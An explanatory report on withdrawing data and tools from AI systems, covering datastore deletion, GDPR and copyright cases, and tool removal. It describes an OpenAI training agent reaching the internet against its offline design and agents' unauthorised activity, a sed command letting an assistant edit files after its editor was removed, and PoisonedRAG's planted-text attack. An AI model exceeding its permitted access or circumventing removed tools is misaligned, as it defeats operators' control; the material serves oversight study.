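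Documents have the clearest advantage when a single fact changes. Suppose Norrvik Shipping had trained an expert on its files before Jonas Weir took over. Deleting the expert would not teach the model the new name, and editing one association inside it would risk the same side effects as editing any other weights. The firm could train a new expert on corrected files and swap it in without involving the other owners, but each of FlexOlmo's experts was trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than a shipping firm is likely to write. Adding a press release to the firm's documents would take a minute.

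Modules make more sense for skills, which are hard to move into a database. GRAM labels whole papers, so a module can also learn a field's methods and way of reasoning. Removing those from an external store would mean removing much of the literature.

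## Deleting data on legal demand: SILO's datastore and the complaints about ChatGPT

The previous sections mostly concerned what a developer or operator chooses to withhold, but people outside the organisation can also make legal demands about its data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. Copyright owners can sue over copies they did not permit. An organisation can meet such demands fairly easily if the disputed text is in an external store. FlexOlmo also let owners opt out of the weights, but only because it had a separate expert for each owner's text.

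Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, proposed sorting text by legal risk before training. They trained the weights only on text that almost anyone may reuse. They put copyrighted books, news, private e-mails and similar material in an external store called a *datastore*.

### Weights trained on openly licensed text

The researchers collected 228 billion tokens from 17 sources and sorted them by licence. Some of the text was in the public domain, such as court decisions and old books, and some was software under permissive licences. Other text, including Wikipedia, could be reused only with credit to the author. They left this text out of their main model because it is unclear how a language model should give credit. It might have to list everyone whose text had influenced an answer.

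About 100 billion tokens of open text remained, 59% of them computer code and 27% legal text, including court rulings. Only 2.9 billion came from books and 0.2 billion from news. The Pile, a popular training collection that contains a lot of copyrighted material, has 47 billion tokens of books.

An open licence also does not cover privacy. Court decisions contain many names, and the team did not filter out personal information, so the weights of a model trained this way could still hold facts that someone has a right to have erased.

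### One word, with and without the books

SILO's better-performing version uses a *k-nearest-neighbours language model* (kNN-LM), which changes the probabilities of the next token directly, whereas ordinary RAG changes only the model's input.

To build the datastore, a program runs the model over every document and saves two things at each position: the vector that the model's last layer computes from the preceding text, and the token that came next. When the model is writing, the system takes the vector for the text so far, finds the nearest saved vectors and looks at which tokens followed them. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a possible next token, $v_i$ the token saved with neighbour $i$, and $d_i$ the distance to that neighbour, then

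$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda\, P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x), \qquad P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}.$$

The first term comes from the weights and the second from the datastore. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is fixed in advance and sets how much the weights count. (The SILO paper prints the formula without the exponential that Khandelwal and colleagues used when they introduced the method in 2020. Read literally, that version would give the most distant neighbour the most influence.)

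One of the paper's examples comes from the sixth Harry Potter novel, where a minister reports a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the weights, which have hardly seen the books, give "Azkaban" a probability of 0.001. The search finds three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3. The nearest and the farthest come from another Harry Potter novel and were followed by "Azkaban", while the middle one comes from a crime story and was followed by "prison". Their influence is 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the datastore gives "Azkaban" a probability of (0.368 + 0.050)/0.553, or about 0.76. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the result is

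$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.76 \approx 0.38.$$

If the publisher demands that the novels be removed, the operator deletes their entries from the datastore. The remaining neighbours predict "prison", and the probability of "Azkaban" falls to 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. If the model had been trained on the novels and its weights gave "Azkaban" a probability of 0.6, the same deletion would leave a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Deletion from the datastore works well in SILO because the developers also kept the books out of the training text.

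### How much of the gap the datastore closed

Min and colleagues compared SILO, which has 1.3 billion weights, with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile. They measured *perplexity*, a model's uncertainty about each next token, where lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The table covers eight kinds of text. SILO had trained on plenty of code, though under more permissive licences than most of the GitHub code in the test. The other seven kinds were scarce or missing in its training data.

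| Kind of text | SILO, weights alone | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company e-mails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Research grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

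On average, the datastore closed 91% of the gap between SILO's weights and Pythia. Adding retrieved passages to the model's input, as RAG does, closed only 27%. But SILO beat Pythia by a wide margin on news and clinical notes, which raised the average and offset weaker results elsewhere. On books, the kind of text most likely to cause a lawsuit, the datastore closed 28% of the gap.

The test also made searching easy, because each kind of text had its own datastore of up to a billion tokens of the same kind, and the system never had to work out where to look. Pythia had no datastore at first, and it did better than SILO when the researchers gave it one. Keeping risky text out of the weights therefore still lowers quality somewhat, and the system also runs considerably more slowly than a model answering from its weights alone. Min and colleagues found that most of the remaining gap came from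 the weights' own predictions, while the vectors used for searching worked well on unfamiliar text. They expected a much larger datastore to narrow the gap further.

### Taking Harry Potter out

To test removal, the researchers measured how well SILO predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels with two different datastores. One held the other six novels among many other books, but not the novel being tested. The second held no Harry Potter novels.

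With the other novels available, the average perplexity was 12.9. Without them, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 measured using the weights alone. Pythia scored 10.1, and its training data contained all seven books, so deleting them from a datastore would not have changed that score.

This is good evidence that removing the novels removes most of the help they gave. It doesn't show whether SILO could still recite a passage, or what would happen if the datastore also held reviews, quizzes and fan sites quoting the books. The operator would have to find those too, a problem that didn't arise in Zhao and colleagues' test with invented authors.

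SILO does not settle the legal question either. Min and colleagues say that an operator may still need permission to put a copyrighted work in the datastore, and that the system can still copy out what it finds there. They claim only that crediting sources and making them easy to remove could strengthen a defence under American *fair use* law, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

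### A wrong birthday

Commercial assistants were trained mostly on the kind of text that SILO keeps out of its weights, and people have already asked for corrections to their data. The best-documented cases come from noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that files complaints on behalf of individuals.

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it held on him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what data it had processed or where the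 data came from.

noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order the company to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the law, and fine it. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent the complainant a reply in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete.

OpenAI's answer makes sense, because the weights contain no record in which the company could change a date. Blocking the name is *suppression*, which controls what a system outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from *removal*, which takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, and warns that researchers and policymakers often treat the two as interchangeable. For ordinary models, only retraining without the data fully guarantees removal. Retraining a large model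 is very expensive, though a developer could collect requests and handle many in one run.

Suppression was also a poor fit here because it would have removed correct facts along with the wrong birthday, and a public figure might reasonably want an assistant to give the right one.

### An invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he was a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and gone to prison for 21 years. None of the crimes had happened, but he is from Trondheim and has three sons.

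noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which it sent to Norway's data protection authority that March, argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to *fine-tune* its model, meaning train it further, until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to the company himself and had received a standard reply.

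noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that by then ChatGPT searched the web when asked who somebody was, and no longer called Holmen a murderer. The organisation argued that this was not enough, because the false data might still be in the model and the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as well as data it shows. It said only retraining the whole model could give Holmen certainty. It also pointed out that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, so the false story could conceivably have become training text. The original conversation was also still available.

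A correction that relies on search depends on the tool working every time, and an assistant with search sometimes doesn't use it. A developer who builds a product on the same model without search gets whatever the weights produce.

The murder story may never have been in the weights. A model with little information about a person can write a fluent biography by filling in likely details, so ChatGPT may have made up the story as it answered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the outlet could not reproduce the claims with ChatGPT or four rival assistants, and that nobody could rule out the influence of earlier prompts without the full chat history. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of past chats had been off and that the answer could be reproduced in other accounts, but it had not shared evidence. The story's correct details don't settle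 whether it was in the weights, because many Norwegian men live in Trondheim and a model could arrive at three sons by chance.

If ChatGPT invented the story when it answered, there may be nothing to delete. Retraining without any text about Holmen would produce a model that had even less information about him and might invent something else. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing training data does not guarantee what a model will output, because models generalise beyond that data. A model that abstains when it has no reliable information about a person would be better for Holmen. The complaint about the birthday came close to asking for this, since noyb objected that ChatGPT gave a wrong date instead of saying that it lacked the data.

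Meeting the demand for fine-tuning by training the model to say that Holmen has committed no crime would put more of his personal data into the weights, and such edits often fail when a question is worded differently.

### Where the complaints stand

The latest records show no published decision on either complaint. Both went to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI came under this rule when it set up an Irish company.

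In the Norwegian complaint, noyb tried to avoid this outcome by arguing that the Dublin office mainly did sales and that decisions about the model were made in the United States, so Norway could act by itself. The Irish authority had nevertheless taken the lead by June 2025. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in August 2026, still listed the case as pending. The Austrian complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025 and was undecided at the end of that year.

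In 2024 a task force of European regulators did comment on accuracy in general. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the task force's view that OpenAI's warnings to users about possible mistakes helped with transparency but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". In that statement, the task force did not specify what technical step would be sufficient.

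### Do the weights contain personal data?

The answer to a deletion request depends partly on whether a model's weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that they do not. On this view, the weights hold statistical relations between fragments of words, and a person's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the system around the model. OpenAI could then resolve Holmen's complaint by fixing ChatGPT's answers, without changing the weights.

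The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a middle position in December 2024, holding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting somebody's data from the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Each model therefore has to be judged on evidence. Extraction depends on wording and effort, and Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can produce a fact in one format and not in another, which suggests that a test could easily miss personal data that can be extracted.

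Researchers often read the GDPR's right to erasure as covering trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still in dispute. Bogen and colleagues also consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since it was trained on thousands of other people's data too.

DSK's October 2025 guide to RAG covers an office that has bought a model and connected it to its own files. The benefits it describes are similar to SILO's. Answers can be more accurate and current, and the office can show which documents the system used and correct or delete a document on request. But the guide also holds that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful. The office remains responsible for personal data that the model carries over from training, and it must respect people's rights with regard to the model as well as the files and the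 vector database.

Suppose Marta Lind, the former head of Norrvik Shipping, asks the firm to erase what its assistant holds about her. Norrvik can delete her files, the passages cut from them and their vectors. It should also check the logs of retrieved passages kept for auditors, because they contain copies of the text. Norrvik can't change the weights, which belong to the company that supplied the model. It can filter her name from the answers, as OpenAI offered to do for the birthday complainant, or ask the supplier to apply her request in the next training run. If neither the firm nor the supplier can tell what the weights hold about her, the firm can't honestly promise that all her data is gone.

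### Song lyrics in the weights

Copyright raises a similar question about the weights, and a court has ruled on this one. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store only what they learned from the training data as a whole, not particular texts, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

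The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have reproduced them by chance, so the models must have memorised them. The court held that memorising lyrics in the weights is itself copying in the legal sense, even if the text isn't readable there, as long as somebody can get it out again. European law lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover keeping whole lyrics in a model. It also found that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because the users' requests had been so simple. The ruling was open to appeal when the court announced it.

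The decision makes the weights a legal problem even if no user ever asks for the songs. A filter could block lyrics in the answers, but the copy would stay in the weights. To remove the copy, OpenAI would have to retrain the model or change the weights, for instance with an edit like the one Merullo and colleagues used to reduce recitation, and then show that the lyrics could no longer be extracted.

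A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The judge held that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because they did not store the photographs. The cases were decided under different laws, and the facts also differed because the Munich court had lyrics that came out almost word for word. Together they suggest that a developer's legal position may depend on how much its model has memorised, which developers can measure and reduce.

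### Retrieved articles

A datastore avoids the argument over what the weights contain only because a text file of song lyrics obviously contains the lyrics. The operator makes one copy when it adds a work to the store and another when the system places a passage in the model's input. If the answer repeats the passage, that may be a third copy. Repetition is a risk because, under the kNN-LM formula, the datastore raises the probability of whatever came next in a stored document.

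Fair use favours uses that are *transformative*, meaning that they give a work a new purpose. In a draft report on AI training released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office thought retrieval less likely to be transformative when a system summarises or shortens the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it links users to them. Readers can use a summary in place of the original article.

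American publishers made a similar argument against Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose system retrieved news articles to answer questions. They objected to summaries as well as word-for-word copies. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let the claim about summaries go ahead, finding it plausible that some followed the articles closely enough to infringe, without deciding whether they did. The same year, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot infringes publishers' rights when its answer contains text partly identical to their articles. That case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns what the user sees, wherever the text came from.

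An operator who moves copyrighted text out of the weights can therefore delete it, but keeps some of the legal risk and may add to it. A model with one article about an election in its input is more likely to follow that article's structure and wording than a model trained on a thousand such articles, which will usually produce its own account. The logs that let an operator trace an answer also give a publisher evidence of which article the system used and how often.

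Licensing may work better for a datastore than for weights. Min and colleagues suggest that an owner might refuse permission for training but allow a work into a datastore, because the owner can withdraw the work later. They also imagine paying owners each time their text contributes to an answer. kNN-LM would make such payments possible, since each token can be traced to the stored entries that influenced it. With RAG, an operator can count how often the system retrieved an article but can't easily tell how much of the answer came from the article and how much from the weights.

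## Withdrawing a tool: ChatGPT's browsing in 2023 and OpenAI's tool-use pause in 2026

Publishers object to assistants fetching their articles from the web as well as to copies in a datastore. In July 2023 OpenAI dealt with one such problem by switching off ChatGPT's browsing tool.

### Browse with Bing, July to September 2023

"Browse with Bing" let ChatGPT search the web with Microsoft's search engine and read the pages it found. OpenAI added it for paying subscribers in May 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled*. Users then discovered that ChatGPT sometimes printed a paywalled article when they gave it the web address and asked for the full text. DailyAI's *OpenAI disables “Browse with Bing” feature for ChatGPT* (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had disabled browsing on 3 July "in order to do right by content owners" while it worked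 on a fix.

The withdrawal took effect at once, but people had known about the problem for at least a week. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023) says its writer noticed it when the head of Bing remarked that Microsoft's own assistant, Bing Chat, kept paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had flagged the page. He promised to suggest that OpenAI check this. A narrower remedy already existed, but OpenAI withdrew the whole tool until it had its own fix. Publishers could flag their pages but could not order the withdrawal, and a flag works only if the application checks for it.

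Subscribers lost access to recent information because ChatGPT without browsing had nothing from after September 2021, BeInCrypto (2023) reported. Many may not have missed the tool much. DailyAI describes complaints on Reddit that it was slow and unreliable and often failed to retrieve data.

ChatGPT went on answering from its weights, and switching off browsing could not remove any publishers' text the model had memorised. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such copying was a rare fault and that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to produce it.

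OpenAI restored browsing for paying users on 27 September 2023, 86 days after disabling it. The new version followed robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Site owners could then restrict the tool without asking OpenAI to withdraw it from everyone.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI had designed the run to work offline, from a stored copy of the web. It stopped the run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a model to get output, so the pause covered internal use of these models with tools as well as their training. OpenAI would lift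 the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap that let the agent reach the internet and doing further security tests. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

News reports differed over the cause of the pause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, linked it to incidents on federal websites over the summer, because OpenAI had disclosed them a few hours before announcing it. OpenAI's own report names the training run of 20 September as the cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and other developers reached outside systems in 2026 despite restrictions, and that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

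Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the eleven days from the incident itself. The wider pause may have been a little shorter, because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run. OpenAI said in its statement that it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use the released models with tools throughout. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year, said that they had not verified the company's repairs.

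The company decided to pause everything, but stopping the first run depended on the people watching it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule, which OpenAI had adopted by August, that aimed to produce an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the safety, security and research teams could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were to pause the activity. In September the monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after some confusion over whether they should.

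OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Every job registers and receives an identifier. Before the model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Stops are not immediate because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, and OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has used it.

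The 35 seconds begin when a person or system gives the instruction, so Control Room would not have shortened the time that staff spent deciding in September. Unlike withdrawing a tool, it stops the model from producing anything more for that job. The surrounding program may keep running and the tools may stay connected, but the model cannot request another tool call. The job also loses any harmless work the model was doing.

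### When a supplier withdraws the tool

OpenAI chose the dates of both its withdrawals, but developers who relied on Microsoft for web search could not choose when they lost it. Microsoft's Bing Search APIs let outside software send a query to Bing and receive a list of results, which made them a convenient search tool for an assistant. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would retire them on 11 August, 91 days later (PPC Land, 2025). The retirement covered every price tier. According to the notice on Microsoft's documentation pages, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025), new users could no longer sign up and Microsoft would disable existing subscriptions.

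Microsoft recommended a replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, which works inside Microsoft's service for building AI agents. PPC Land put the cost increase at 40% to 483%. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that large customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would keep their access, so a supplier can withdraw a tool from some customers and leave it available to others.

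The replacement also made audits harder. The old service returned its results to the developer's application, which could log them, filter them and pass them to any model. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers using Grounding with Bing Search would see only the model's answer with links to sources, not the raw content the search returned. An operator who switched could therefore no longer record what the model had read.

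Suppose Norrvik Shipping's assistant had used the old service and nobody had read the notice. On 12 August the assistant's searches would have failed, and it might have answered from its weights instead. Norrvik could have avoided this by signing up with another search company. Substitution is useful here because it keeps one supplier's decision from disabling the assistant.

### Withdrawal for some users only

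Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for computer security work, varies what a model will do depending on who is using it. The Decoder describes three tiers. The public gets GPT-5.5 with its standard restrictions. Vetted defenders get the same model with looser filters, and a smaller group that tests systems with their owners' permission gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that refuses far fewer requests.

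OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to demonstrate a published flaw in a widely used web framework. A security team might need such a demonstration to check its own fix. On a default account, a filter flags the request, or the model declines to write the attack and offers harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks whether a server runs the faulty version. For a vetted user, the model writes the demonstration and builds a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

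Both users in this example are using a model with the same knowledge. The restriction consists of the model's learned refusals and the filters around it, so it differs from a locked database that only trusted users can search. The default message suggests rephrasing if the flag seems wrong, which is reasonable advice for someone whose innocent question set off the filter, but it also shows how much the restriction depends on recognising a request from its wording.

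The tiers also rely on OpenAI knowing who is using an account. According to SecurityBrief UK, individuals with access to the most permissive models must turn on stronger account protection, while organisations can confirm that they use phishing-resistant sign-in. Because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can presumably move a user to a lower tier as quickly as it can change an account setting.

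### Which functions survive

A file editor is a tool, while changing a file is a function that several tools can perform. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists fifteen tools in one set of test software, including command lines, file editors, a file reader and a text search, but notes that a model typically uses only two, a command line and an editor. The table shows what four tools of these kinds and a web browser can each do.

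| Tool | Read a file | Change a file | Find a phrase in many files | Add up a long column of figures | Fetch a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| File editor | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| File search | Matching lines only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Command line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it has network access |
| Web browser | No | No | No | No | Yes |
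| Weights alone | No | No | No | Unreliably | No, but may have memorised the text |

Let $T(f)$ be the set of tools that can perform function $f$, and let $R$ be the set of tools that the operator removes. Then

$$f \text{ is lost} \iff T(f) \subseteq R \ \text{ and the weights cannot perform } f \text{ alone.}$$

For changing a file, $T(f)$ contains the editor and the command line, so removing only the editor doesn't take away the ability to change files. To take away reading as well, an operator would also have to remove the file reader and the file search, because the search prints part of what it finds. Removing the command line alone takes away reliable addition, because no other tool in the table provides it.

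The entry for fetching a web page depends on which tools are present and how the operator has set up the command line. For example, in the week of July 2023 when OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's browsing, it gave subscribers Code Interpreter, which ran programs without an internet connection and so could not replace the browser. Subscribers could also use plugins, which were tools from outside companies, and some of these could open a web page from its address. Users who had installed one of those may still have had the function that worried publishers.

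The rule also explains why OpenAI defined tool use broadly in September 2026. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused internal runs that could, among other things, execute code. By pausing every kind of tool use, the company avoided having to work out which other tools could do what search does. The models could still do what their weights allowed without tools, such as explaining a scientific method or writing a program for somebody else to run.

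### A file editor removed

Suppose Norrvik's assistant maintains the firm's website, and 40 pages still name Marta Lind as chief executive. To correct a page with a file editor, the assistant sends the file name, the old text and the new text. The application replaces the text and returns a confirmation. The assistant repeats this for each page.

Now the firm decides that the assistant should read the website without altering it, and removes the editor but leaves the command line. When an employee asks for the name on the contact page to be corrected, the assistant can run this:

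`sed -i 's/Marta Lind/Jonas Weir/g' contact.html`

The command replaces every "Marta Lind" in the file with "Jonas Weir", producing the same page the editor would have. If the assistant writes `*.html` in place of the file name, one command changes all 40 pages. Removing the editor therefore left the assistant able to edit pages and made a mass change easier.

Norrvik would do better to protect the files. If it makes the pages read-only for the account the assistant runs under, the assistant can't change them with either the editor or the command line. It can still write out the corrected page in its answer for an employee to paste in, but then a person decides whether the website changes.

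Coding agents regularly use the command line in this way. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a training method that gives an agent separate tools to search, read and edit files, partly so that researchers can see what it is doing. The agent may still do these things through the command line, so the researchers had to write software that infers from each command whether the agent was searching or reading. They detect edits by comparing a digital fingerprint of the whole project before and after each step. An operator who removes the editor but keeps the command line faces the same problem, because they lose a log that lists every change in a fixed form and must interpret a log of commands instead.

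*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) measured how agents' work changes when they have only a command line. It tested four models on SWE-Bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The first pair of columns gives the average number of times an agent changed a file it had already edited. The second pair gives the share of writing actions that created or replaced a whole file.

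| Model | Repeat edits per task, all tools | Repeat edits per task, command line only | Whole-file writes, all tools | Whole-file writes, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 3.3 | 0.4 | 28% | 64% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 39% | 76% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 51% | 76% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 3.0 | 1.3 | 28% | 57% |

Without an editor, all four models still changed files, but they made fewer small corrections and wrote more files in one go. Fewer repeat edits don't by themselves mean that the result was better or worse. The effect also depends on the agent. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) limited agents to running code and compared tasks that change existing software with tasks that compute an answer. Even on the same software-changing tasks, the effect on cost differed between agents based on Claude and those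 based on OpenAI's Codex.

An agent with a command line can also make new tools. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) writes its own programs for editing, viewing and searching files as it works, and it designs its editing tools to suit the problem. In one case it wrote a search program that it could then call with a single short command. The set $T(f)$ can therefore grow while the agent is working, so an operator's earlier inventory may miss some tools.

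### What removal experiments measure

Developers of agents often remove one tool at a time to see which ones are worth keeping. Performance drops most when the removed tool supplies specialised data or programs that no other tool can replace.

*Zephyrus* (2025) removed tools from an agent that answers questions about the weather. Without its forecasting program, the agent got none of the forecasting tasks right. Its other tools provided past climate records and a climate simulator, and no model's weights contain next week's weather. Removing the simulator slightly improved results on the easier tasks, because the agent had sometimes used it for short-term forecasts even though its instructions recommended the forecasting program. An agent can therefore substitute a worse tool even when the better one is available.

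*CompAgent* (2025) tested an agent that checks whether images break content rules. It measured performance with F1, which approaches 1 only if the agent flags most unsafe images and few safe ones. With every tool, the agent scored 0.93. The score fell to 0.68 without the tools that describe an image, to 0.71 without those that detect faces, objects and text, and to 0.67 without LlavaGuard, a model built for judging unsafe images. The three losses were about the same size, and in each case the remaining tools could not make up for the missing ones.

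*A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) reports that a legal agent did markedly worse on every task without the two tools that supply legal knowledge. The underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, had presumably learned some law in training, but not enough to make up for losing the tools. *CompileAgent* (2025) describes an agent that turns the source code of real projects into working programs. It succeeded on 89% of projects with all its tools and on 71% without the tool that has several models discuss a problem.

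None of these teams set out to study control, and their choice of what to remove limits what their results can tell an operator. *CompileAgent* did not test the agent without its command line, because the task requires one. The legal study kept two core tools for a similar reason. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) proposes judging a tool by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. If $S$ is the full set of tools, the usefulness of tool $t$ is roughly

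$$U(t) = P(\text{correct} \mid S) - P(\text{correct} \mid S \text{ without } t).$$

The study applied this to system logs, developers' chat messages and a list of reported issues, which an agent could consult while repairing software, and predicted that only the logs would help. It kept the command line and the file-changing tool throughout, treating both as necessary. But the agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* changed files with the command line alone, so the file-changing tool may be less necessary than the study assumed.

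Measuring tools by removing one at a time also underestimates their effect when they overlap. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with both a file editor and a command line, 79 without the editor, 77 without the command line and 5 without either. Removing only the editor lowers the score by one point and removing only the command line lowers it by three, but removing both lowers it by 75. On this evidence, a developer who wants a simpler, less expensive agent can safely drop the editor, but an operator who wants to prevent the agent from changing files would achieve almost nothing by doing so.

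To test a withdrawal, the operator has to remove all the tools that share a function and see whether the agent can still perform it. Fifteen tools have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible combinations, too many to try, so it makes sense to start from a table of functions like the one above. The operator should also test the model with no tools, since it may be able to perform the function from its weights alone.

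### Hosted and downloaded models

A *hosted* model runs on a company's servers, and users send it requests. Every tool call passes through software that the company controls, so the company can withdraw a tool from everybody at once. It can also withdraw the model itself, as Control Room does for a single job. A developer building on a hosted model decides which tools to connect, but the hosting company can still cut off the model.

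Whoever runs a downloaded model connects its tools, and the ability to use them comes with the weights. OpenAI published two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and their model card has a section on training them for reasoning and tool use. *Zephyrus* ran its removal tests with the larger of the two. Its researchers chose the forecasting program and the other tools themselves, and OpenAI could not take any of them away.

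Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave as a reason for delaying the release that nobody can recall the weights once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek account of the TechCrunch story on his July 2025 remark. A developer can publish an improved version, but the old copies keep working. OpenAI could pause tool use in September 2026, and end the pause eleven days after the incident, because the models ran on its own machines. For a downloaded model, any limit on tool use has to come from the weights, which a user can train further, or from the person running the copy.

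Some withdrawals do affect downloaded models, because the tool runs on someone else's computer. When Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs, software that relied on them lost access whether it used a hosted model or a copy on someone's laptop. A website can refuse automated visitors of either kind, and Norrvik's read-only pages would stay unchanged whichever model tried to edit them. Whoever owns the search engine, the site or the files has this control, but it doesn't extend to the user's own machine, where a downloaded model can search a saved copy of Wikipedia that no supplier can switch off.

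## Finding a planted document: auditing a retrieval corpus and auditing weights

An operator can withdraw a source only after discovering a problem with it. Attackers can make that difficult by planting false text in the collection an assistant searches or in the text a model learns from. An auditor then has to find a few bad documents among millions, or a planted behaviour in billions of weights.

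### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how little planted text it takes to mislead a system that answers from documents. They chose target questions, picked a wrong answer for each (such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI) and added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the language model the five texts closest to each question. It produced the chosen wrong answer for 97% of the target questions with Google's PaLM 2, and for 88% to 97% with seven other models. The simulated attacker could not see the store, the search program or the model.

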